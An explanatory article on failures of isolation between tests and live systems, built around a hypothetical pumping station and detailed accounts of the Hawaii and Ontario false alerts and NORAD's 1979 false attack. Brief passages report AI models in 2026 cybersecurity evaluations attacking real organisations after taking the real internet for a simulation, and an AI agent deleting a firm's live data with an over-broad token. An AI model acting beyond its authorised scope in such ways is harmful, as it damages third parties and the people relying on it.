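# Failures of isolation between test modes and live execution

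## What separates a test from live execution

Organisations run tests, drills and simulations to learn how equipment, software or people would behave in real situations, without bearing the consequences. This depends on isolation, which is whatever prevents test activity from changing things outside the test. Isolation has failed in missile-warning centres, at a stockbroker, at a small software firm and, in 2026, while AI companies were measuring how well their models could break into computers.

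On 25 February 2026, at about half past twelve Eastern time, phones with the Xbox app installed began to display several test notifications in quick succession. A reporter for the games site Kotaku (2026) received eight. Each contained the words "a dummy message sent via Braze" and a request to take a screenshot. Braze is a platform that companies use to send notifications to their customers. Xbox apologised within two hours but gave no cause. In *Xbox mobile test message ‘Braze’ spam floods phones after test push escapes*, written for the security company Bitdefender, Constantinescu (2026) inferred that somebody had made a familiar mistake, either matching the list of test recipients to real customers or launching the message without limiting its audience. In either case, the message was clearly labelled as a test, but the restriction on who would receive it failed.

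### The terms, at an invented pumping station

A hypothetical pumping station lifts storm water from a low-lying district into a river. A sensor measures the depth in the sump, the pit where the water collects. A control program reads the sensor and commands two pumps and an outlet valve. An operator watches a screen and can override the program.

Live execution means running a system so that its outputs take effect on real people, money, data or equipment. Actuation is the step at which an output changes something outside the system, such as sending an alert, placing an order or, at the station, closing the relay that starts a pump. The control program can run through a dry week without actuating anything, but it is still executing live because any command it issued would reach the pumps. A barrier is a specific means of keeping test activity from reaching actuation.

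Production is the system that real users depend on, which here is the computer at the station. Staging is a copy of that system for trying out changes, such as a second computer in the engineers' office running the same program. Test mode is a setting within a system that suppresses or diverts its outputs, so it doesn't require a copy. In test mode, the station's own computer works out a command but writes it to a log instead of sending it to the pumps.

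Shadow mode looks much like test mode from the outside, but a system in shadow mode runs on live inputs. Its operators withhold its outputs, usually to compare its decisions with those of the system in charge. For example, a new control program might shadow the old one for a whole winter, reading the actual water depth without starting any equipment. Test mode doesn't require live inputs, so a tester can feed in readings for a flood that never happened.

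A sandbox is a computing environment built to confine the effects of whatever runs inside it. One definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, has an untrusted application run with only essential permissions, usually without free access to the file system or the network. A staging system, by contrast, is built to resemble production. An office computer with a working connection to the pumps can be a good staging system, but it isn't a sandbox because commands run on it can reach the pumps.

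A simulation replaces part of the world with a model. The engineers might write a small program that calculates how fast the sump would empty, and have the control program send commands to it instead of to real pumps. A sandbox limits what the control program can reach, and a test can have either one without the other. If the computer running the simulated pumps is also connected to the real ones, a wrong address in a settings file is enough to start a motor.

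The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* defines a drill as a coordinated, supervised activity and groups it with exercises in which participants actually react to a scenario, for instance by opening communications or mobilising staff. A drill therefore involves people taking real actions by design. At the pumping station, the telephone actually rings and the operator walks to the panel. Many exercises mix real and simulated actions, so someone has to know which are which. In the functional exercises that the State of Tennessee describes in *Exercise Types*, managers respond in real time to a scripted scenario, while the organisers usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment.

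### Five protections and how each fails

Suppose the operator rehearses a flood by giving the control program an invented depth of four metres and checking that it orders both pumps on and the valve open. The real sump is almost empty, so if the real pumps started, they would run dry and wreck their seals. Five things could keep the rehearsal harmless.

The simplest is a label, in words or machine-readable code, that marks an event as a test or as real. The invented reading carries the word TEST, which the screen shows in a banner. Every route to the pumps stays open, though, so the label protects them only if each person and program on the route receives it and responds correctly. An older alarm program with no field for the word passes on only the number. A colleague who comes in halfway through sees four metres, misses the banner and starts the pumps by hand. Even an accurate label may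 not stop a test message from reaching the public. Next TV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern* reports that some subscribers received an email whose body stated that only integration tests used the template. Labels can also contradict each other. In Hawaii in 2018, a drill recording contained both the word "exercise" and "this is not a drill", according to *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a briefing to the US communications regulator.

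The next safeguard is the mode setting. The operator switches the program to test mode on Monday afternoon. Overnight a technician restarts the computer, and the program comes back up in its default mode, which is live. On Tuesday the operator types in four metres and both pumps start. This is a mode error, because she did what she intended but the system was in a different mode from the one she assumed. A mode setting can also cover less than its name suggests. If the engineers added the outlet valve years after they wrote the test mode, the setting may block the pumps but still let the valve open. Wiley told the regulator that in Hawaii, tests and live alerts shared the same interface, login and confirmation prompt, so only a menu choice distinguished them.

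The operator rehearses on an office computer with no cable or network route to the station, so nothing she does there can affect the station, whatever she believes. The difficulty is knowing that the connection is still missing. A contractor installs a modem for remote maintenance, or the company merges the office network with the station's, and nobody corrects the drawing. The rehearsal then looks the same as before until a pump starts. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, failed in this way in 2026. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither the company nor its partner had noticed left it open. After a test attack appeared on live missile-warning displays in 1979, the North American air-defence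 command, NORAD, barred its test computer from joining the main system without advance coordination, according to the papers that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to the president's national security adviser.

The office computer may need to collect depth readings from the station, so the cable has to stay. The protection then depends on the office computer lacking the credential needed to send commands. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission to act. The station's controller takes commands only from holders of a certain password, and the office computer has a different one that permits only reading. This protection fails if an engineer sets up the office computer by copying the station's files, including the password. It also fails if the credential permits more than its holder realizes. The car-rental software firm PocketOS had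 created a token for managing web domains, but the token could also delete live data, as the firm's founder, Jer Crane, explained in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*.

Last, the engineers can build the office copy without the code that sends commands to the pumps. That copy then can't start a motor, even if someone makes a wrong setting, leaves a stray cable connected or leaks a password. But unused code tends to stay in programs. The station's program still contains a purge routine, unused for years, that runs both pumps at full speed until somebody stops them. This is dormant code, which is no longer supposed to run but is still installed and can still be called. If a programmer reuses the old purge command for a new function, any machine that missed the update will run the purge routine instead. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US securities regulator,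 the SEC, describes disused trading code that remained "present and callable" at the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

Labels and mode settings leave the ability to act in place and depend on a correct response to a sign or a switch. The other three remove that ability, so they are stronger when they work as intended. Drills can't remove it completely, because participants need their hands, keys and telephones to practise. Requiring a second person's approval can help there. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony for the US communications regulator, recommended that more than one authorised person check the content of any alert that would reach a large share of the population.

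Several protections may be no safer than one if a single mistake can remove them all. If an engineer copies the station's configuration file to the office computer, that one act can switch the program to live mode and supply both the pumps' network address and the password, which the company may have counted as three separate barriers.

### Three directions of failure

In most of the well-known incidents, test activity has real effects. For example, a flood rehearsal starts the real pumps. *What Was That asdf Email?* (Eden, 2024) explains to a domain-name company's customers why they had all received a test email, which made some of them fear that an intruder had taken over their accounts. A test may take effect entirely electronically, or through a person who mistakes it for a real event and responds with real equipment.

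The opposite failure occurs when people or programs treat a real event as a test. The operator finishes her rehearsal at noon. Ten minutes later, a cloudburst raises the depth to four metres, and she clears the alarm because she thinks it is left over from the morning. The harm comes from pumps that stay off. Repeated false alarms make this more likely. Constantinescu said of the Xbox messages that repeated pointless notifications teach people to ignore the genuine ones. Both failures can also occur in a single incident. In a later assessment of its 2026 evaluations, Anthropic concluded that its models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. The attacks they made on that basis affected real organisations.

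A third kind of failure appears only after testing ends, when test protections stay on in a live system. For example, engineers testing a new controller for a pumping station might divert its pump commands to a log, then forget to remove the diversion when they put the station into service. The screen would show both pumps running, because it displays the commands, not readings from the motors. The pumps would actually be off, and the first storm would flood the district.

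Measures against one of these failures can make another more likely. For example, if the control program restarts in test mode after a power cut, a rehearsal will never start a pump unexpectedly, but the station may spend a storm writing commands to a log instead of running the pumps. If it restarts in live mode, the district stays dry, but the operator's next rehearsal could burn out two pumps. Live mode is clearly the better risk for a flood station, though many people would choose test mode for a system that sends missile warnings to a whole state.

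None of this applies to a test that people knowingly run on a live system. Once a year the staff start the real pumps with real water to check that the motors still turn. If a pipe bursts and floods a cellar, isolation has not failed, since nobody was relying on it. Any fault lies in the decision to accept the risk. The person who approved the run may not have known the state of the pipes or warned the neighbours, or a gentler check may have been enough. A deliberate live test still has a scope, which is the set of systems and actions its organisers have authorised, whether or not it could reach others. If they approved a run of one pump and the procedure started both, starting the second was a failure of isolation, even though the rest of the test was deliberate.

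### Why testers stay close to the live system

A distant copy is the safest place to test, but if it differs from the original, it can hide the fault that the testers are looking for. In the office simulation, the outlet valve opens as soon as the program commands it. The real valve takes forty seconds to open, and until it does, the pumps push against a closed pipe. The program therefore passes every test in the office and damages the pumps on the first wet night. To find the fault, the engineers must either make the model valve as slow as the real one, which they can do only if they already suspect the problem, or try the program at the station.

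Rehearsals with people raise the same difficulty. Wiley reported that Hawaii's emergency agency ran missile drills without warning the officers on duty, to make the conditions closer to those of an actual emergency. Anthropic gave a similar reason for including realistic detail in cybersecurity evaluations, which is to measure what a model could do against real targets. It also called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Realism adds risk beyond the extra connections, because each cue that organisers remove to make a test convincing could have helped a participant, human or machine, recognise it as a test. McGinnis favoured regular practice in a closed environment, such as the test laboratory that FEMA runs for staff who issue alerts. Such practice keeps people proficient without affecting the public, though it cannot show whether the live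 equipment would carry a real warning.

The main documented cases match the five protections as follows; Hawaii and NORAD each appear twice.

| Protection | Main cases | What went wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Hawaii, 2018; NORAD, 1979 | Contradictory words in a drill recording; a test attack that staff could not at once tell from a real one | Wiley; Odom |
| Mode setting | Hawaii, 2018 | Same interface, login and prompt for tests and live alerts | Wiley |
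| Missing connection | NORAD, 1979; AI evaluations, 2026 | A test computer able to join the main warning system; internet access that the testers thought absent | Odom; Anthropic |
| Missing credential | PocketOS, 2026 | A token for web domains that could also delete live data | heise online |
| Absence of code | Knight Capital, 2012 | Disused trading code still installed and callable | SEC |

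## How a drill became a public missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. The alert went to phones, televisions and radios, and the phone version ended with "This is not a drill". There was no missile; a warning officer had sent the alert during an internal drill. The agency took 38 minutes to correct it over the same channels.

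The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, presented preliminary findings on 30 January. Its final report, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, published in April, concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. The state assigned its own inquiry to a retired brigadier general, whose report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), blamed weak management controls, poor software design and human factors. A second state review, the Hawaii Department of Defense's *Preparedness Report* (2018), agreed with all his findings. Some of the times given in the inquiries differ by about a minute, and the officer disputes some of their findings about him.

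### The drill at the change of shift

Missile drills were still fairly new to the agency. Its staff had practised the checklist 26 times and had used their current alerting software, AlertSense, for only about a month. A drill opened with a mock telephone call from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would tell the state about a real launch. Wiley told the FCC's commissioners that a drill ended with an officer sending a test message, which was supposed to go no further than FEMA's gateway, the federal computer system that relays alerts to phone companies and broadcasters.

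The checklist in Oliveira's memo lists six actions for the first five minutes. In a drill, staff only pretended to perform five of them, such as sounding the sirens and closing the steel doors of the operations centre. The sixth, activating the emergency alert system, was the only one that could reach the entire population, and the checklist marked it "Actual". The officer at the terminal therefore logged in to the real alerting software and chose the test version of the message.

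The midnight shift had already run the drill once that night without trouble. Its supervisor decided to run it again, without warning the officers, during the change to the day shift, because that is a difficult time to respond to an attack. McGinnis later testified that the supervisor mentioned the plan to the day-shift supervisor only minutes beforehand and put nothing in writing. The day-shift supervisor assumed that the outgoing officers would do the drill, and so was not in the watch centre when it started. Oliveira found that the timing added to the confusion about who was in charge and which shift was working through the checklist. He also found that the shifts had been running their own drills outside the agency's formal exercise programme, without its controls.

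At 8:05 by the FCC's timeline, or 8:06 by Oliveira's, the midnight supervisor phoned the watch centre from outside the room and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it included "this is not a drill". Civil Beat (2018) reported that the state later released a 24-second version with long beeps over the redacted parts.

The officers started the checklist. One pretended to set off the siren and called out that it was done. The officer at the alerting terminal had logged in and was waiting for that announcement. His drop-down menu listed "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert", and he selected "Missile alert". The software displayed the same question for tests and live alerts, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked yes.

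### Thirty-eight minutes

At 8:08 the watch centre learned what had happened when the officer's own phone sounded the alert tone. By 8:10 the state's adjutant general had told the governor that the alert was false and had confirmed with Pacific Command that there had been no launch. The midnight supervisor told the counties over a dedicated line that there was no threat and that "this is a drill", while residents were reading on their phones that the threat was real.

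At 8:12 or 8:13 a colleague took over the officer's mouse and cancelled the alert. Cancelling an alert only instructs downstream equipment to stop repeating the message. It doesn't recall the message from phones that have already shown it or send an all-clear.

Some people learned informally that the alert was false. According to Oliveira's log, an agency employee posted a denial on a personal Facebook page at 8:13, and the broadcaster Hawaii News Now sent one to users of its app at 8:19, after a call from the state's defence department. The agency posted its first public denial on Twitter at about 8:20, and the FCC counted this as the first authoritative announcement. Governor David Ige passed it on at 8:24. He said he could not do so earlier because he did not know his Twitter password.

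The correction to phones and broadcasts did not go out until 8:45 because nobody had prepared one. The checklist had no step for a false alert. Staff discussed which category of message to use and believed, wrongly according to Oliveira, that they had to consult FEMA first. They did not call FEMA until 23 minutes after the alert, and everyone on the call agreed on the category after 45 seconds. Meanwhile, calls from the public were swamping the Hawaii agency's phone lines. Staff had access to services that give emergency personnel priority on congested networks, but none reported using them, according to passages of the final report quoted in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). The agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist lacked an all-clear. Oliveira thought the delay would not have happened if they had written one in the previous two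 months.

### The story of the wrong button

For more than two weeks, officials said that someone had sent the alert by accident. Vern Miyagi, administrator of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, told a press conference on the day of the alert that "the wrong button was pushed", CBS News' *Hawaii missile alert* reported. The agency's statement that day (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, 2018) gave the cause only as human error.

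The officer gave a different account in writing when he returned to work on 16 January. He said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", so he believed an attack was under way and sent the live alert on purpose. The public found out only when Wiley presented the FCC's preliminary findings. MPR News then corrected the earlier story to say that the officer had mistaken a drill for an emergency, rather than picking the wrong menu item by accident.

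Wiley was cautious about the statement because the officer had refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators could not judge whether he had really believed in the attack or was covering for a mistaken click. Wiley did note in his favour that he correctly remembered hearing "This is not a drill". The officer could have got those words from the alert on his own phone, which ended with them, but he placed them in the telephone call, where they were not supposed to be, and that would have been an odd thing to guess. By April the FCC had dropped its caution, and its final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018), states that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real". His account is probably true, but it rests mainly on his word.

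The officer who sent the alert spoke to reporters on 2 February, a week after the agency had fired him, and said he had been "100 percent sure" that the threat was real. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Button pusher’ feels ‘pretty guilty, devastated’ over false missile alert*, he said that somebody had picked up a handset and interrupted the loudspeaker. In an interview with Civil Beat (2018), he said that the colleague who answered the call had been slow to put it on speaker. A late start would explain why he missed the opening words, but not the closing ones. He also said that his colleagues "went about their tasks like it was real". People behave the same way in a good drill, so he could not have judged from their behaviour whether the threat was real. The other officers reported that they had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill.

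Much else about the officer is disputed. He said he had been on sick leave when the FCC's investigators came, and that the FCC had misread this as a refusal. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that he had also declined to answer the state's questions when he handed in his statement. Oliveira wrote that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and that colleagues were not comfortable working with him. The officer denied this and said nobody had counselled him about such mistakes. He remembered taking part in about five earlier missile drills, but Civil Beat (2018) reported that Oliveira could not establish that the officer had taken part in any.

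Which story is right matters for prevention. A better menu would help someone who clicks the wrong line, but the officer said he chose the line he wanted. Oliveira recommended a prompt asking whether the user really wanted to send a "Real World" missile alert, and the officer would have answered yes to that as well. Strictly speaking, he did not make a mode error, because he understood what the software would do but misunderstood the telephone call. The shared menu left the live alert within reach of someone taking part in a drill.

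### A label that contradicted itself

It isn't certain how "this is not a drill" got into the recording. Wiley said that the midnight supervisor had departed from the drill procedure and used wording meant for a live alert. According to Oliveira's log, the supervisor recorded the notification script from the agency's checklist manual, and Oliveira recommended removing "Real world" and "This is not a drill" from the practice version. He also told reporters that scripts could vary. His account suggests that the supervisor may have followed a faulty script.

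The agency put the word "exercise" at both the start and the end of the recording. Officers who heard all of it could tell that everything in between was part of the drill, including the statement that it was not a drill. Officers who missed one end of the call could still hear "exercise" at the other. But anyone who heard only the middle heard a message that could have been used word for word in a real attack.

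Saying "this is not a drill" during drills could also do harm in a real attack, because it teaches officers that the phrase doesn't mean much. The phrase carries particular weight in Hawaii because a warning about the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor used it. The FCC remarked on its "regrettable resonance" there, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*. In its final report, the FCC advised agencies to keep such phrases out of tests, use wording such as "This is a test" and restrict which employees can write or change a drill message.

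### How little doubt is enough

The officer said he was certain the threat was real. Someone far less certain could reasonably have sent the alert too, because failing to warn people of a real missile would be much worse than sending a false alarm.

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, *F* the cost of a false alert and *M* the cost of missing a real attack. An officer who sends the alert pays *F* if there is no attack, so the expected cost of sending is (1 − *p*)*F*. An officer who stays silent pays *M* if there is an attack, so the expected cost of silence is *pM*. Sending is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

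*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The 1,000-to-1 ratio and the other numbers in the example are illustrative.

Before hearing any words, an officer might think that one such call in 10,000 is real. That is 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold, so the officer should not send an alert. Then the officer hears "this is not a drill" and doesn't hear "exercise". If 90% of real calls would sound like this, but only 1% of drills would, because of a bad script or a faulty loudspeaker, then the words are 90 times as likely in an attack as in a drill. They raise the probability of an attack to about 0.9%. This is about nine times the threshold, so by this rule the officer should send the alert, even though the officer still thinks a drill is more than 99% likely.

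The same arithmetic shows how loose wording in drills could do harm in a real attack. If half of all drills sounded like this one, the words would be less than twice as likely in an attack as in a drill. Hearing them would raise the probability of an attack to only about 0.02%, so an officer who followed the rule would not send an alert even if a missile were coming.

The result depends heavily on which harms *F* includes. McGinnis warned that false alerts can shake the public's trust and so endanger people in later emergencies. If counting that later harm makes a missed attack only 100 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold rises to about 1%, and an officer who puts the chance of a real attack at 0.9% should not send the alert.

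An officer can also ask a colleague before deciding. Suppose the answer would settle the matter, but the delay would do harm *D* if the attack were real. Asking first then has an expected harm of *pD*, which is lower than that of sending at once whenever *p* is below *F* / (*F* + *D*). A missile from North Korea would leave roughly 12 minutes of warning, and a fifteen-second question would use about a fiftieth of that. If *D* is likewise a fiftieth of *M*, then with the original ratio *D* is 20 times *F*. Asking first is then better at any probability below about 4.8%, so the officer at 0.9% should ask.

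An officer who is 100 percent sure has no reason to ask for confirmation. The people most likely to skip a voluntary check are those who are confident but wrong, so an agency that wants the check has to make it compulsory.

### Whether better training would have been enough

Poor training was arguably the main fault. The other officers heard the same call and understood it. Staff had received only a basic introduction to AlertSense, which many of them thought inadequate, and the agency kept no proper training records. The officer himself told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that training had not kept up with changes at work. Better training would almost certainly have shortened the 38 minutes, because some of the delay came from staff not knowing they could issue the correction on their own authority.

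Training would have done less to prevent the alert itself. The officer did what the agency had taught him to do in an attack, which included working through the checklist as fast as possible. More practice would have made him faster at this, but it would not have supplied the words he had missed on the telephone. If Oliveira is right that the officer had confused drills with real events before, his supervisors had already counselled him about it without success.

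Each drill put an officer one or two clicks away from sending a public alert. In its final report, the FCC counted six missile drills in the eight days before 13 January, as Civil Beat noted, a rate far above the norm for emergency agencies. The FCC concluded that holding drills so often without proper safeguards had made a false alert more likely.

At that rate an agency would hold about 270 drills a year. If one drill in 1,000 led to a live alert (an invented figure), the chance of at least one false alert in a year would be about 24%. Training that made the mistake ten times rarer would cut this to about 3%. Such training would be well worthwhile, but 3% a year is still a high chance of a false missile warning.

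### Pickering, 2020

Two years later, the Canadian province of Ontario sent out a false nuclear alert for a different reason. At 7:23 on the morning of 12 January 2020, phones, televisions and radios carried a report of an incident at the Pickering Nuclear Generating Station, east of Toronto. The Government of Ontario investigated and confirmed that the duty officer who sent the alert had no information about any incident and was trying to carry out a routine test.

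At each change of shift, a duty officer was expected to log in to the live alerting system to make sure that it could be reached, and then log out. The officer would next log in to a separate training system and send a practice alert, which went nowhere. That morning the officer logged in to the live system, believed that they had switched to the training system, loaded a ready-made message about Pickering and sent it. Unlike the mistake in Hawaii, this was a mode error: the Ontario officer was right about the event and wrong about the software. (Some AI models made a similar mistake about their setting in the 2026 evaluations.)

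The training and live systems were easy to confuse. They accepted the same login, and an officer could have both open at once on one computer. They also shared the same message templates, and the practice versions did not include a word such as "exercise". The screens differed mainly in colour, font and the words "training" and "live".

Even so, the live system gave more warning than the one in Hawaii. Its prompts indicated that continuing would send a live alert, and the user had to re-enter a password as the final step. The officer completed these steps without noticing. One likely reason is habit, since people who click through nearly the same sequence on a practice system every few days may stop reading the prompts. Fatigue may also have contributed. The officer, who had been in the job for a little over two months, was working a seventh consecutive day and a third consecutive twelve-hour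 shift.

The decision threshold is irrelevant to this case because the officer had nothing to weigh up. As far as the officer knew, there was no accident to warn anyone about and the message would reach nobody.

The officer recognised the mistake immediately, but the correction took 108 minutes, nearly three times as long as in Hawaii. Ontario had a written procedure for ending an alert sent in error, but nobody referred to it that morning. Six supervisors, three of them off duty, joined the discussion, and most supervisors had neither training on the alerting system nor access to it. Pelmorex, which runs the national alerting network, repeatedly advised against a second alert because it thought one would undermine public trust. Some senior officials also wrongly linked the alert to a brief loss of power at the plant during the night.

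Ontario had a chance to learn from Hawaii. Trainees brought up the Hawaii missile alert during a course for duty officers in November 2019, but the course gave them no specific instructions for preventing or handling a similar mistake. The investigators found no evidence that the province's emergency agency, Pelmorex or the council that oversees the network had changed anything because of the Hawaii alert.

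Guam had a case resembling Hawaii's in August 2017, when an unauthorised test put a civil danger warning on two radio stations shortly after midnight. Other false warnings have had different causes, and an agency that treats them as drills sent out by mistake will fix the wrong thing. On 30 November 2026, Washington State's emergency managers apologised for tsunami sirens set off by mistake after a real but distant earthquake in Alaska, according to Focal News' *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026). No drill appears to have been involved. Residents believed the sirens and evacuated, and the state is reviewing its decisions, according to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026). In the United Arab Emirates, the authorities blamed a technical malfunction for false emergency alerts in 2026, according to Lacsina's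 *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction*.

### The remedies

On the day of the alert, Hawaii's agency suspended missile drills, began requiring two people to activate and verify every test and every real missile warning, and set up a command that could cancel an alert within seconds. Within weeks it had prepared a correction message, required that supervisors receive notice of every drill, and asked its software vendor to separate the test environment more clearly from the live one. Oliveira recommended going further, with a supervisor's password for each menu selection, a separate computer for simulations, and no drills during shift changes.

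Ontario began by changing the order of its shift-change test and requiring two duty officers to carry it out. It introduced different logins for the live and training systems, and it marked every test message as a test. It also wrote a new procedure for ending a false alert immediately and promised training and access for all supervisors.

The two cases make it possible to judge roughly what the main remedies would have achieved, assuming that each officer's account is true.

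| Remedy | Hawaii, 2018 | Pickering, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the alert as live | Little use, since the officer meant to send a live alert | Prompts already did this, and the officer missed them |
| Different login for live alerts | Little use, since he would have chosen the live login | Would probably have stopped the alert |
| Drill messages that contain only test wording | Could have corrected him even if he heard only part of the call | Would not have stopped the alert, but the public would have seen that it was a test |
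| Second officer's approval | Would probably have stopped the alert | Would probably have stopped the alert |

McGinnis argued that a second officer's approval would have prevented the Hawaii alert, because the sender was the only person there who thought the attack was real. This is convincing only if the second officer can see which alert is about to go out. The sender's colleagues believed they were in a drill and expected a test message to go out. A colleague who saw only the question whether to send "this Alert" could easily have approved it, thinking it was the test. A clearer prompt is therefore important for the second officer, even though it would have done little to stop the sender.

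Ontario could require two people for its own tests, but it does not control the national alerting system, which still allowed one person to write and send a live alert. The province therefore said it would recommend to the network's oversight council that two people verify every live alert. Such a rule also requires two people on duty, and the investigators found that Ontario's new duty officers regularly worked alone.

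## Simulated data in live warning systems

In Hawaii and Ontario, an officer chose to send the message that reached the public. Simulated data can also get into a live warning system without anyone deciding to send it, because the machines along the way handle it like real data.

At the pumping station, the depth sensor might send the control program a message every second containing a sequence number, the time and the depth. To test the program, an engineer writes messages describing an invented flood to a file and feeds them to the program. These messages need the same layout as real ones, or the program would reject them. The program can then distinguish them only by a test marker inside the message or by the line on which it arrives. If the invented messages have no marker and arrive on the same line as real ones, the program will treat the flood as real.

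The best-documented cases come from NORAD, whose command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the warning network to the US Senate. Satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and ground radars tracked the missiles themselves. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its backup in Maryland.

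### The false attack of 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD was still developing its new computer system, 427M, but already relied on it for live warnings. Its officials had recognised the danger of testing software on the same machines. They had asked for a separate computer but had not got the money, according to a NORAD message described in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary. They had scheduled a test of new attack-warning software for 9 November. According to the U.S. Space Force, the plan was to simulate a world war, with hundreds of artificial launch messages, on an offline backup system.

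The most detailed account of the preparations is a secondary source, Travaglini's conference talk in *Epic Incidents of History* (2023), which lists Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents among its references. That morning, officers tried to play a tape of data tagged as a test into the communications computers through a device called the Message Generator Recorder. The device failed to connect properly, so they tried an untagged tape they had used before to show that untagged data would override tagged data. The equipment behaved ambiguously, and the officers did not believe it had connected.

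Then a circuit carrying satellite data through Buckley air base faltered, and the device ended up connected through a backup route. The last real message from Buckley was number 001, and the tape happened to start at 002. Receivers use sequence numbers to detect missing messages, so the tape appeared to continue the satellite data without a gap. Travaglini found no evidence that anybody had started the transmission by hand.

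NORAD's screens now showed a mass attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes to President Carter in the report that Odom forwarded. The system passed warnings on automatically, so this one also appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, and they began the alerting procedure for a mass raid.

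Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details that did not fit a real attack, and NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, an emergency telephone call among senior officers. The next level up, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was false, so nobody called the president into a further conference. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times, with test data reaching the live system for three minutes and eight minutes passing before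 NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way. The two accounts may refer to different decisions.

By then, according to the National Security Archive, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board. According to Travaglini, the fighters were ordered only to prepare for launch, but poor communications led some of them to take off.

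The nuclear forces' response is less clear. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert. Forden, Podvig and Postol wrote in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that missile crews received warning of a massive strike and strapped themselves into their chairs. Both accounts could be true if the crews received a preliminary warning but no order to raise their alert level.

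The best-known part of the story is also the most doubtful. In 1996 Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, published an account he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In it, Odom wakes Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then calls back to report 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from phoning the president when Odom calls again to say that other warning systems show nothing. The Archive's 2012 collection accepted this story, and UPI (2019) repeated the 3 a.m. time.

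Three in the morning in Washington is one in the morning in Colorado, which is hard to reconcile with officers setting up a test "on the morning" of the 9th. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another early call, in which the Pentagon told Odom about a missile launched off the coast of Oregon, also a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater list a false launch report from the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, on 3 October 1979, which may be the same event. Gates was retelling someone else's memory 17 years later, and he or Brzezinski may have merged two incidents.

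### How much the silent sensors proved

Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring because redundant sensors and human judgment had corrected the error. The sensors did provide good evidence that no attack was under way. If satellites missed a mass launch once in 1,000 times and radars once in 100 (both figures are invented), and their failures were independent, both would miss a real attack once in 100,000 times. The odds of an attack therefore fall by a factor of about 100,000 when neither detects one.

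That calculation no longer holds if the two sets of data pass through the same machine. If a shared computer would lose both of them once in 500 times, seeing nothing in either set cuts the odds by a factor of only about 500. In the actual network, the satellites and the newest radars for submarine-launched missiles, called PAVE PAWS, sent data directly to all four command posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD. The direct lines therefore let SAC and the Pentagon check NORAD's display against data that had not passed through NORAD.

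Sagan was less reassured than Brown. According to the Archive's summary, he argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the false attack had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. During missile tests, the sensors would have been detecting real launches. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences held in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. If each involved ten minutes of doubt, a test that leaked at a random moment would have had about a 1 in 670 chance of overlapping with one of them. That chance is small for a single leak, but a political crisis can last for weeks and affects how officers interpret everything they see.

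### Was it the wrong tape?

Newspapers reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. Gates repeated this account, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also states that a technician mistakenly inserted the tape into a NORAD computer.

The declassified record doesn't support that simple story, which the Archive calls a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing the 427M computers, and its output "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display", words that the Archive quotes with a reference to Sagan's history. A review board like those that investigate air crashes spent four months on the cause. In the letter that accompanied its report, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that further tests, the last on 14 February 1980, had not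 reproduced the precise way the Message Generator Recorder failed. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

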